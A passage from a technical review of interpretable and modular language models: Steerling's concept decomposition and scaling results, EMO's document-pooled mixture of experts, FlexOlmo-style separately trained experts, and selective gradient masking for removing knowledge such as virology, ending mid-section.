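Here *k* is the sum of the named concepts, *u* is the sum of 101,196 discovered concepts, and the residual *ε* is what remains of *h* after subtracting both. Each concept has a fixed direction and an activation between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that direction to add. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts are active for any one token.

The last step of the model is linear, so the score of each possible output word is also an exact sum of three parts. Suppose the model is completing "She scored a" and considers "goal" and "film". With invented numbers, the sums might look like this:

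| Source | Activation | Score for "goal" | Score for "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football (named) | 0.8 | 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4 | 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4 |
| Film music (named) | 0.2 | 0.2 × −0.5 = −0.1 | 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6 |
| One discovered concept | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Residual | | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 3.1 | 1.0 |

The named part contributes 2.3 to "goal", the discovered part 0.5 and the residual 0.3, for a total of 3.1. That is 2.1 higher than the total for "film", which makes "goal" about 8 times as likely. If an operator sets only the football concept to zero, the total for "goal" falls to 0.7 and the total for "film" rises to 1.4, so "film" becomes about twice as likely as "goal".

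The decomposition is exact only because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the sum would be correct even if the concepts were random. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a large residual would leave the decomposition exact but uninformative, so they add three terms to the training loss. These reward the model for detecting the named concepts, for reconstructing the rest of the hidden state from discovered concepts, and for keeping the named and discovered parts from overlapping. Removing the residual reduced accuracy too much. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, levelled off at about 0.31 without the residual and 0.36 with it.

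The sum also covers only the final step. It shows that the football concept raised the score of "goal", but not why the 32 transformer layers activated that concept for the sentence.

### Amplifying and suppressing a concept

In the example, setting football to zero also raised the score of "film" from 1.0 to 1.4, because football had been pushing it down. Over a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, such side effects can promote unrelated words. When the team subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the scores of "problem" and "breakpoints" went up. Their remedy is to subtract a concept only from words whose scores it raises. In the example, "goal" would still fall to 0.7, but "film" would stay at 1.0.

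To amplify a concept, the team adds its direction to the hidden state at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onward. They scale the addition so that its largest direct effect on any word's score is the same for every concept. To suppress a concept, they add the opposite direction and also apply the selective subtraction. Later layers respond to the added direction, so its full effect can't be predicted from the exact sum.

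Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model wrote 128 tokens from a fixed opening, and Mistral-Small gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for the quality of the writing. The harmonic mean of the two average scores is high only if both averages are high.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
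| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the writing was much worse. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. According to the team, this was because no directions had been injected during training. They then added four short rounds of steering practice to a further 150 billion tokens of training, using text with concept labels on individual tokens. Steering improved, but its combined score was still slightly below that of plain prompting on the earlier version.

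Most steering methods have to estimate a direction from a finished model, whereas Steerling's directions are parameters that the model uses for every prediction. Even so, they did not reliably control the model until the team trained it to respond to them.

The directions also overlap, so the features are still in superposition, although their directions are known and a quarter of the features have names. Madsen and colleagues write that the module "sidesteps superposition by construction" because each concept has its own direction. But 134,928 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions cannot all be perpendicular, so adding one also adds a little of others. The 101,196 discovered concepts overlap even more, because the team saved memory by building them all from 256 shared directions.

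### Four measures of the concept module

The claim that interpretability improves with size depends on four measures:

| Measure | What the team computes | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Average error in predicting which of the 33,732 labels apply to a passage | 0 |
| Independence loss | How strongly the named and discovered parts vary together | 0 |
| Concept contribution | The share of an output score that comes from concepts and not from the residual | 1 |
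| Known-concept alignment | How well the words that a named concept favours match its name, as rated by Mistral-Small | 5 |

Labels apply to whole passages, while activations belong to single tokens. The team therefore bases the concept loss on *p*, the probability that a concept occurs at least once in the passage. If the concept's activations on three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, then *p* = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The error is −log *p* if the label applies and −log(1 − *p*) if it does not.

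The independence loss is proportional to the sum of the squared covariances between every number in the named part and every number in the discovered part. It misses nonlinear relationships. It also has no upper limit, so a value such as 1.55 means little by itself.

For concept contribution, the formula is

contribution = (|named| + |discovered|) / (|named| + |discovered| + |residual|)

For "goal", that gives (2.3 + 0.5) / 3.1, or about 0.90.

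### Scaling laws for interpretability

The team trained ordinary and diffusion models with and without the concept module, on backbones (the transformer without the module) from about 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters. They then fitted each measure *m* to the training compute *C*:

*m*(*C*) = *e* ± *A* × *C*^(−*β*)

Here *e* is the limit the measure approaches with unlimited compute, *A* sets how far from the limit it starts, and *β* sets how fast the gap closes. The sign is plus for measures that should fall and minus for those that should rise. For concept contribution in the diffusion models, *e* is 1 and *β* is 0.134, so ten times more compute multiplies the remaining gap by 10^(−0.134), or about 0.73. A model with a concept contribution of 0.915 would move to about 0.938.

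Compute is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The same compute can thus train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. A second formula separates the two:

*m*(*P*, *D*) = *e* ± (*A*_P × *P*^(−*α*) + *A*_D × *D*^(−*β*))

All four measures improved with compute in both kinds of model. Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with parameters, alignment improved mainly with data, and contribution depended on both, so no single split of a compute budget between parameters and data is best for all four. Guide Labs' shorter account of the results, *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), suggests that a larger hidden state has more room to keep concepts apart, while more text clarifies what each concept means. The explanation for hidden state size fits the geometry of superposition, in which wider models can represent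 the same number of features with less overlap.

### Predictions against results at 8 billion parameters

The team next predicted Steerling's values from the smaller models alone. This was a demanding test because Steerling used 7.6 × 10^22 operations, nearly 250 times the largest target budget for the smaller models with a concept module. Those budgets ran from 10^19 to 3.09 × 10^20 operations, a factor of about 31, although Madsen and colleagues describe their experiments as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute.

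| Quantity | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 2.25 | 2.61 | 2.72 |
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known-concept alignment | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Validation loss is the ordinary language-modelling loss on text held back from training. The prediction of 2.61 was good for such a long extrapolation. The error of 0.11 means Steerling gives the correct token a probability about 10% lower, on average, than the formula predicted. A straight line on logarithmic axes predicted 2.25, which was much less accurate.

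The predictions for contribution and alignment were also close, though the error for contribution looks larger when expressed as the residual's share of the score. The formula predicted a share of 8.5%, and the measured share was 12.4%, nearly one and a half times the prediction.

Independence loss is the weak point. Guide Labs reports that it was better than predicted, which is true of the prediction from compute. But the formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens fitted the small diffusion models much better, and Steerling's loss was about two and a half times what that formula predicted. The value also depends on when the team measured it. It was 1.907 after pretraining, 1.550 after the further training phase, for which the team had changed this term of the training loss, and 2.863 after instruction tuning. Steerling is therefore not quite a larger model in the same series.

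### How much the fits can support

The formulas based on compute explain between 49% and 75% of the variance among the small models. The formulas that separate parameters from tokens explain 62% to 94%, as expected, since they have five adjustable constants instead of three. Their better fit to the small models did not reliably give better forecasts. At 8 billion parameters, they predicted contribution more accurately than the compute formulas did, but alignment and independence less accurately.

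The data also do not show where improvement stops. In the compute-based fits for diffusion models, three of the four limits equal the best possible value, which happens when the points do not yet curve enough to reveal a plateau. For alignment, the same formula gives a limit of 3.92 in diffusion models and 5.0 in ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues advise reading such limits as bounds on the plateau rather than estimates of it.

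Some of the measures are also less informative than they sound. A low concept loss is easy to achieve because almost all of the 33,732 labels are absent from any given passage. In the held-out text the team used to check the labelling model, passages received about 8 labels each. A detector that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022, almost the same as the measured 0.002. The team presents an error of up to 0.0004 as a close match, but that is about a fifth of the measured loss.

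Concept contribution also counts discovered concepts, which have no names. If the named part of "goal" contributed 0.1 and the discovered part 2.7, the measure would still be 0.90, but a reader would learn almost nothing. One of the team's trials suggests that this matters, because compressing only the directions of the discovered concepts lowered contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80 while alignment stayed the same. A score for the named concepts alone would better measure how much of the model a person can read.

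Alignment is the most relevant of the four because it connects a direction inside the model to a meaning. It rises with more data, which is interesting because the training loss does not reward it directly. However, the language model that judges alignment also named the concepts.

### Trials at small scale that misled the team

The 8B run also showed that small experiments had been wrong in two clear cases. A diffusion model learns by restoring hidden tokens, and its developers must choose how many to hide. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the team compared hiding a random share throughout training with hiding a growing share as training went on. The second method did very slightly better, so the team used it for Steerling.

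This choice hurt accuracy over the full run. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy peaked around the midpoint and then fell by roughly a quarter. To check the cause, the team continued training from the final checkpoint for 10 billion tokens with each method. MMLU accuracy rose from 0.298 to 0.416 with random shares and fell to 0.280 with heavy masking.

The second case was in the concept module, where independence loss stayed low for two-thirds of the run and then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. The team attributes this to heavy masking combined with a schedule that gradually replaced the correct labels with the model's own guesses, and notes that the effect was not visible in the small trials. A measure can therefore follow a smooth scaling law and still change sharply and unexpectedly when a schedule that seemed harmless in a short run has much longer to act.

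One of the warning signs came from the concept module, but they diagnosed these faults by plotting the scores against the training schedules and running controlled comparisons, as engineers would with any model.

### Cost in capability

Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, about 11% below the 57.8 average of six open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling beat the two weakest, Llama 2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3), but scored well below the strongest, OLMo 2 7B (67.3). The gap was larger after instruction tuning, when Steerling averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4.

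These comparisons cannot isolate how much the concept module reduces performance, since the models also differ in data, compute and training methods. The small models allow a cleaner test because the team trained them in matched pairs. The team concludes that the module reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. But the module grows only about fourfold across these models while the backbone grows about 600-fold, so the module's share of the parameters falls from about 89% with a 10-million-parameter backbone to about 4% in Steerling. The smallest models with a module therefore do unusually badly for their compute, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is.

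The fitted limits show how strong this distortion could be. For ordinary left-to-right models, the fits predict a loss at unlimited scale of 1.857 without the module and 1.193 with it. This implies, implausibly, that adding the module would greatly improve a very large model, and the uncertainty in both figures is wide. The fits show no sign that the module increases loss more as models grow, but they could miss such an effect. A plain 8-billion-parameter model trained on Steerling's data would be a more convincing comparison.

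### Finding and repairing faults

Madsen and colleagues describe a way to debug the model without retraining it. A user looks up which concepts produced a bad output, retrieves similar passages from the training data, and suppresses the concept responsible. None of the four measures shows how often this works. They test whether the module works as designed, and the steering evaluation tests whether a concept appears on request, but not what else changes.

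The named concepts may not reveal why the clinic's summariser sometimes drops the "no" from "no history of diabetes". The library consists mostly of topics, with 38% of its concepts in science and 8% in medicine. The correct and incorrect summaries are both about diabetes and medical history, so the same named concepts might be active in each. The retrieved passages may not reveal the cause either, because the system picks them for their resemblance to the output, and the team does not claim that they influenced it.

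A direct test would be to plant known faults in a model and compare how often people find and repair them with and without the concept readings. Guide Labs has released the base and instruction-tuned models and the tools for reading and steering concepts, so outside researchers can run this test.

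## EMO: expert groups that can be used apart from the whole model

Steerling's named concepts account for only the last step of an otherwise ordinary transformer. EMO, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of California, Berkeley, has divisions inside the transformer itself. It is a mixture of experts. In their survey, Gao and colleagues treat this design as the main example of explicit modularity because a router determines which parts process each input. The parts of most such models are of little use alone, but Wang, Bhagia and Min (*EMO*, 2026) changed the training so that a small group of experts can do one kind of work without the rest.

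### How the router assigns tokens to experts

A mixture of experts replaces the single MLP block in a layer with many smaller ones, and its router gives each of them a probability for the current token. If *x* is the token's list of numbers at that point, the layer computes

output = Σ *p*_i × *E*_i(*x*) + *S*(*x*)

The sum runs over the *k* experts with the highest probabilities *p*_i. *E*_i(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *S*(*x*) is the output of a shared expert that processes every token (some models have none). All tokens use the same attention heads. This design is meant to reduce the computation needed to run large models. EMO has 14 billion parameters in total but uses about 1 billion for any one token, because only 8 of its 128 experts are active.

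The router selects experts separately for each token, so a paragraph about kidneys can pass through most of the experts in the model. Training usually encourages this, because developers add a penalty for uneven use. Without the penalty, the router may send nearly all tokens to a few experts, and the others then learn nothing.

### Why ordinary experts are not modules

Wang and colleagues trained a standard mixture of experts with the same architecture and data as EMO. To see how the standard model's experts had specialised, they took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 training documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. The clusters corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names, definite articles and forms of "to be". Ai2's *EMO* (2026), a plain-language announcement of the model, gives the example of a health article for which the cluster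 of possessives and definite articles held more of its tokens than any other, so the article was grouped with other texts that use "the" or "your".

Other studies of ordinary models have more mixed results. *RouterInterp* (2026) tracked about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal text and code. Some experts processed an unusually large share of the tokens from one source, but experts generally did not correspond to particular sources. In *DBES* (2026), a benchmark of expert specialisation, the Qwen3 models had fairly separate groups of experts for medicine and law, while the groups in DeepSeek and GLM models overlapped much more. Routing can also depend on language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared routing for Hebrew and English text. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of the experts were used disproportionately for one of the two languages, compared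 with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They scored every neuron inside the experts of six ordinary models by the size of its contribution to the output, weighted by the router's probability, and picked the top 6.25% for each domain. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. So these models have neurons for medicine or mathematics, but the neurons are scattered over experts that also serve other domains. An expert with more medical neurons tends to receive more medical text, which explains why some studies find domain preferences and others find no clear boundaries.

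However, a model that routes a domain's text mostly to certain experts may still need the others, so this pattern alone doesn't make it modular. The direct test is to keep the experts that a domain uses most, delete the others and measure how well the model still performs. The standard model's scores fell by about 10 points when Wang and colleagues kept a quarter of its experts, and by about 15 when they kept an eighth.

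### One pool of experts for each document

EMO's training relies on documents usually staying on one subject, and it uses no subject labels. For each document, the router's probabilities determine a pool of experts, and the router can send the document's tokens only to experts in that pool.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Average each expert's probability over all the tokens in the document.
2. Put the *d* experts with the highest averages in the pool.
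3. For each token, set the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero, rescale the rest to sum to 1, and select the top *k* as usual.

Suppose a layer has four experts, the pool size *d* is 2, and each token uses one expert. The document is "the kidney filters blood", and the probabilities are invented.

| Token | A | B | C | D | Standard choice | Choice from pool A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
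| the | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | C | B |
| kidney | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | A | A |
| filters | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | B | B |
| blood | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | A | A |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |

A standard model would send "the" to expert C, which might handle articles in every kind of text. Here C is outside the pool, so "the" goes to B, with a rescaled probability of 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. Over many medical documents, B would have to learn to process "the" as well as words about kidneys. This duplicates some work, but it lets the group process a whole medical sentence without C.

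The load-balancing penalty appears to conflict with this rule. It is proportional to

*n* × Σ *f*_i × *P*_i

where *n* is the number of experts the router can choose from, *f*_i is the share of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *P*_i is that expert's average probability. Even use gives a value of 1. In the example, A and B each get half the tokens, so the value is 4 × (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 1.4, and training would push some of them towards C and D. Many systems calculate the penalty over only a few documents at a time, which causes just this problem. Wang and colleagues instead counted the tokens over many documents at once. If a second document uses C and D as heavily as the first uses A and B, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens and the value is 1.0, even though each document keeps to its own pool. With the usual local calculation, training was unstable.

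The pool size used in training also mattered. In shorter trials, a model always trained with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, when it kept 32 experts per layer, but only 33.6 with all 128. Wang and colleagues therefore chose a random pool size for each document, from 8 up to all the experts the router can choose from. The resulting model scored 37.0 with 32 experts and 38.1 with 128.

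### What a group can do alone

Wang and colleagues trained the final EMO model on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion in a second phase. To extract a group for a subject such as physics or law, they ran the model on sample questions, ranked the experts in each layer by average routing probability, and kept only the top ones. One sample question was enough if it came with a few worked examples. Groups picked at random soon did no better than guessing.

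The table gives scores, without further training, on MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The last column is for a model that trained in the standard way on 1 trillion tokens and used document pools only in the final 50 billion.

| Experts kept | EMO, MMLU | EMO, MMLU-Pro | EMO, GSM8K | Pools only at the end, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
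| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

Keeping a quarter of EMO's experts lowers scores by about 1 point, and keeping an eighth lowers them by about 3 on MMLU and less on the other two tests. The standard model loses far more, 10 and 15 points respectively. EMO's losses look a little bigger when compared with the score for guessing, which is 25 on MMLU. The full model scores 17.8 points above that, so a loss of 2.9 is about a sixth of its margin over guessing. The standard model with 16 experts loses nearly all of its margin.

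The difference also shows in the written answers. In one problem, Harry slept 9 hours and James slept two-thirds as long, and the task is to find how much longer Harry slept. With 8 experts per layer, EMO correctly answered 3, while the standard model repeatedly wrote "2005". The small group still makes mistakes that a larger one avoids. Asked for the yearly cost of four $15 car washes a month, EMO gave the monthly figure of $60 with 8 experts and the correct $720 with 32.

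EMO's routing clusters correspond to subjects such as health, US politics, news reporting, and film and music. Wang and colleagues compared expert use between domains, using 20 million web documents that other researchers had sorted into 24 domains. The standard model used experts in similar proportions for most pairs of domains, with a similarity above 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical. In EMO, the similarity was mostly below 0.4. The difference was clearest in the later layers, and expert use in the early layers of both models had little structure by domain.

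A group works only if the operator knows roughly what the questions will be about. On MMLU's miscellaneous category, "Other", EMO's groups of 32 and 8 experts did worse in the shorter trials than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues left this category out of their averages, which is reasonable because no single group should suffice for a mixture of subjects. The weak result is also some evidence that abilities in different subjects are located in different experts.

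Ordinary designs may be enough for an operator who wants a smaller general-purpose model. Zhou and colleagues removed the least important 25% of neurons across the experts of their six models, and the models kept 91% to 98% of their original performance on average. This cut is much smaller than removing seven-eighths of the experts, but it required no special pretraining.

### Whether the full model matches a standard one

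Wang and colleagues write that EMO "matches" the standard model when both use all their experts. Their table also includes MC9, an average of nine multiple-choice benchmarks, and Gen5, an average of five benchmarks on which the model writes its answer.

| Model and training tokens | MC9 | Gen5 | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1 trillion | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
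| EMO, 1 trillion | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| Standard, 130 billion | 60.1 | 51.0 | 37.5 | 15.8 | 5.2 |
| EMO, 130 billion | 59.1 | 49.2 | 38.1 | 15.5 | 4.2 |

Saying that EMO "matches" the standard model is a little generous. After 1 trillion tokens, EMO is ahead by 0.4 points on MMLU and behind by 0.8 to 1.9 points on the other four benchmarks. The average gap is about 1 point. Each difference is small enough to be noise, and the table has no margins of error, but EMO is also ahead on MMLU and behind on the rest in the shorter runs, so it is probably slightly worse overall. The gap is largest on GSM8K, where EMO solves about 14% fewer problems than the standard model.

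This loss adds to the loss from discarding experts. For someone choosing between the two designs, perhaps the fairest comparison is between an EMO group and the complete standard model. On MMLU, the EMO group scores 39.9 with an eighth of the experts, and the complete standard model scores 42.4. That is still a good trade for anyone short of memory, but less obviously so for a developer who can run the whole model and wants separable parts for control.

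Using pools only at the end of training may be a compromise that takes less compute. The model trained this way scored 13.0 on GSM8K with all its experts, between EMO and the standard model. It lost 3.5 points on MMLU with a quarter of its experts and 6.9 with an eighth, so it is less modular than EMO but far more modular than a model that never used pools. If this works on larger models, developers could make an existing one partly modular without training it again from scratch.

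### Experts trained on separate data

The more obvious way to get an expert in medicine is to train one on medical text. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, did this for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. (Bhagia and Min worked on both FlexOlmo and EMO.)

Each data owner starts from the same public model with 7 billion parameters and makes a model with two experts, both copies of the public model's MLP blocks. The owner trains only one expert and its entry in the router, while the other expert and the attention heads stay frozen. Because every new expert is trained to work with the same frozen parts, Shi and colleagues can combine them without joint training. They simulated seven private collections, including news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts.

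The main benefit of training experts separately is control over data. A company could activate the expert trained on its internal code only for staff with permission to see that code. If a data owner withdraws, the operator can delete the expert trained on that owner's data, and no other expert will have trained on it. This guarantee isn't possible with EMO, because all its experts and attention heads trained together on all the data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert in a test, the model got worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

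Deleting data does not necessarily remove the ability it teaches, though. The team filtered news articles out of the public model's web training text, but the model still scored 76.0 for news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo. It evidently learned most of the skill from other text.

Keeping an expert in the model also puts its owner at some risk because others may be able to extract training text from the weights. Shi and colleagues prompted models with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and generated ten continuations per document. FlexOlmo with the maths expert closely reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary model trained on the maths collection and 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on it.

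FlexOlmo raised the public model's average score over 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. In a smaller comparison with four experts, FlexOlmo, which keeps the data apart, averaged 47.8, while a mixture of experts trained jointly on the same data averaged 51.5. The joint model used about twice as much training compute, so keeping the data apart doesn't account for the whole gap. With equal compute and half the data, the joint model averaged 46.3. FlexOlmo also takes more computation to run. The full version has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion for each token, and even a version with three experts needs 2.5 times the computation of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model.

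Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) developed an earlier method at Meta, *Branch-Train-MiX*, which gives up the guarantee to allow further joint training. They trained copies of Llama 2 7B separately on maths, code and Wikipedia, combined the MLP blocks as experts, averaged the attention weights, and then trained the combined model on all the data. The combined model averaged 47.9 on their tests, compared with 44.5 for a single dense model given the same data.

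The routing analysis shows that an expert's label can be a poor guide for debugging. Without a load-balancing penalty, the model relied mostly on the maths expert and hardly used the code expert. With the penalty, the code expert became dominant for both code and maths. School-level maths problems went mainly to the code expert and the original Llama expert. Someone looking for an arithmetic fault in the maths expert could therefore be looking in the wrong place, because the label describes what the expert was trained on, not what the router uses it for.

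### Replacing an expert

In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and use tools. They added experts for maths, code, tool use and safety to a finished 7-billion-parameter model. The combined model averaged 49.1 over seven categories, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything. To improve one expert, a developer retrains it and the small router, and Morrison and colleagues report that this leaves the other experts unaffected.

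Of these projects, this one comes closest to modular repair, and the added experts interfered little with one another. The model scored 57.9 on maths after the maths expert was added, and 56.2 once it had the other three as well. Abilities without their own expert declined more. Chat fell from 48.9 in the original model to 38.7 in the final one. Tool use fell from 25.3 to 19.9 as the maths and code experts were added, and recovered only when the model got a tool-use expert. Full retraining also lowered the chat score, to 43.2, so modular training accounts for only part of that drop.

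The parts are also less separate than in FlexOlmo. Freezing everything except the experts worked badly for this kind of training, perhaps because following instructions depends on attention as much as on stored knowledge. Morrison and colleagues had to let the attention weights change during reinforcement learning and then average them across the separately trained models. Deleting the maths expert would therefore leave some effect of the maths training in the averaged weights.

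### Debugging, so far a proposal

Wang and colleagues suggest several ways EMO's expert groups could make a model easier to control and debug. An operator could disable the groups for gambling or adult content in an app for children. A monitor could raise an alarm if a maths question activated the experts for creative writing. Developers could take out a group, improve it and put it back. Ai2's list of open questions includes interpretability, control and how to update a module without disrupting the rest.

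They tried only the last of these ideas, in a preliminary test. They took a group of 32 experts out of EMO, trained it further and returned it to the full model. The full model improved, but less than the group had on its own. They give no scores and do not report whether the model got worse at other subjects, which is the result that matters most for debugging. None of the projects described here traced a particular fault to a group of experts and repaired it there.

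The clinic's summariser, which sometimes drops the "no" from "no history of diabetes", suggests why that could be hard. Correct and incorrect summaries are both medical text, so EMO would probably send both to the same group. Knowing the group might narrow the search from 128 experts per layer to 16 or 32, but would not explain the error. For this error, a standard model whose experts specialise in small grammatical words might offer a better clue. The fault may instead be in the attention heads, which every group shares. If it is in the medical experts, EMO's design has an advantage, because retraining them should affect how the model handles legal or political text less than retraining an MLP block that every document uses.

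There is also little evidence about larger models. Wang and colleagues trained EMO at only one size, in runs of 130 billion and 1 trillion tokens, and at that size it fails seven out of eight school-level maths problems. The FlexOlmo models differ in size mainly because some have more experts, each of which started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The closest thing to a comparison across sizes is in *DBES*, which found distinct groups of experts for medicine and law in Qwen3 models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. That suggests separation by subject need not fade as models grow, and that the way a developer trains a model may matter more than its size. But *DBES* measured how the router distributes text, not whether the groups work alone, and the standard model that Wang and colleagues trained shows how much the two can differ.

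The tests of EMO also don't show that disabling a group would remove the model's knowledge of that group's subject. They keep one group and delete everything else, which shows that the group is sufficient for its subject. An operator who wants to take gambling out of a children's app needs the group to be necessary, meaning that no other experts can do the same work. Nothing in EMO's training prevents several groups from learning the same thing.

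## Selective gradient masking: storing a capability where it can be deleted

Selective gradient masking is designed to let a developer delete one part of a model and keep the rest, whereas EMO's training lets a group of experts work without the rest of the model. Before training, the developer sets aside a small part of the network's weights for one body of knowledge, such as virology. Text on that subject then changes only those weights. After training, the developer sets them to zero, and ideally the model knows no more virology than if it had never seen the text.

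Data filtering, the obvious alternative, leaves the unwanted text out of training, so it needs accurate labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. Masking could produce two models from one training run, a full version for vetted researchers and a reduced one for everyone else. Unlearning, another alternative, retrains a finished model to suppress the knowledge. It takes much less compute, but further training often restores the knowledge.

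### Gradient routing

The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). Each training example produces a gradient, which measures how changing each weight would affect the loss. Normally, every example can change every weight. Cloud and colleagues multiply the gradients by a mask, usually of zeros and ones, that depends on the example, so that one kind of data trains only one region of the network.

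They applied the mask to the activations, using an operation that keeps an activation's value but stops the gradient from passing back through it. Suppose a neuron computes *h* = *w*₁ × *x* and the next step computes *w*₂ × *h*. The gradient for *w*₁ passes through *h*, so the mask keeps *w*₁ fixed. But *w*₂ comes after *h*, so it still learns from the text. Earlier layers also lose the part of their gradient that would have come through *h*, which distorts their training.

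Shilov and colleagues instead compute all the gradients normally, then set those of the protected weights to zero before the optimiser uses them. Both *w*₁ and *w*₂ stay fixed, and the remaining gradients are undistorted. The difference was large in a model they trained on Wikipedia. With the original method, the final losses were roughly those that a model trained on filtered data had reached a fifth of the way through training.

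### One training step

Shilov and colleagues set aside one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 neurons in each MLP block. What happens in a training step depends on the label:

| Text | Designated weights during prediction | Designated weights after the step | Other weights after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled for removal | Active | Change | Stay fixed |
| Labelled to keep | Temporarily zero | Stay fixed | Change |
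| Unlabelled | Active | Change | Change |

The other weights help to predict a virology paper because it is written in English, but they cannot store anything new from it. The model has to predict text labelled to keep without the designated weights, as it will after they are deleted. Unlabelled text trains the whole model as usual. Developers can leave text unlabelled when their classifier is unsure about it, and this category can be very large. In the Wikipedia experiment, it included 90% of the articles that were not about biology.

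A virology paper that the classifier misses can therefore change any weight. Cloud and colleagues conjectured that most of what the model learns from it will still go to the designated weights, an effect they call absorption. By then, labelled papers have trained the designated neurons to respond to virology, so the missed paper activates them strongly. The gradient of a weight is the activation feeding into it multiplied by the error at its output. If, for example, a designated neuron has an activation of 2.0, an ordinary one has 0.2, and the error is 0.5 for both, the gradients are 1.0 and 0.1. In plain gradient descent, the weight fed by the designated neuron then changes ten times as much as the other.

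The direct evidence for absorption is mixed. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and then measured gradients on new text without any masks. The designated weights had much larger gradients for Spanish than for English, as expected if absorption occurs. The other weights had gradients of similar size for both languages, so Spanish did not clearly affect them less. The team suggests that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports no strong separation of this kind in small exploratory experiments.

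### Removing Spanish and biology

The English and Spanish model had 64 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories. Shilov and colleagues left some of the Spanish unlabelled to imitate a classifier that misses some of it. A filter would let the same text into training. When the classifier missed 1% of the Spanish, the masked model was almost as bad at Spanish after deletion as a model that had never seen any. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering did at every nonzero miss rate they tested. It also left the model worse at English than filtering did, with a final English loss about equal to what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

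They also varied how much English the classifier wrongly flagged for removal. Masking still removed more Spanish than filtering across most combinations of the two errors, except when the classifier missed no Spanish. If a developer has perfect labels, filtering is the better choice.

In the second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and aimed to remove biology. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labeled whole articles, so articles on other topics still contained some biology. The researchers compared masking against two filters. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, and the strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

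These models are too small for tests that ask questions about dangerous knowledge, so the results are losses and not accuracy scores. The team converted each loss into the amount of compute that an ordinary model would need to reach it. Here that amount is a share of a full ordinary run:

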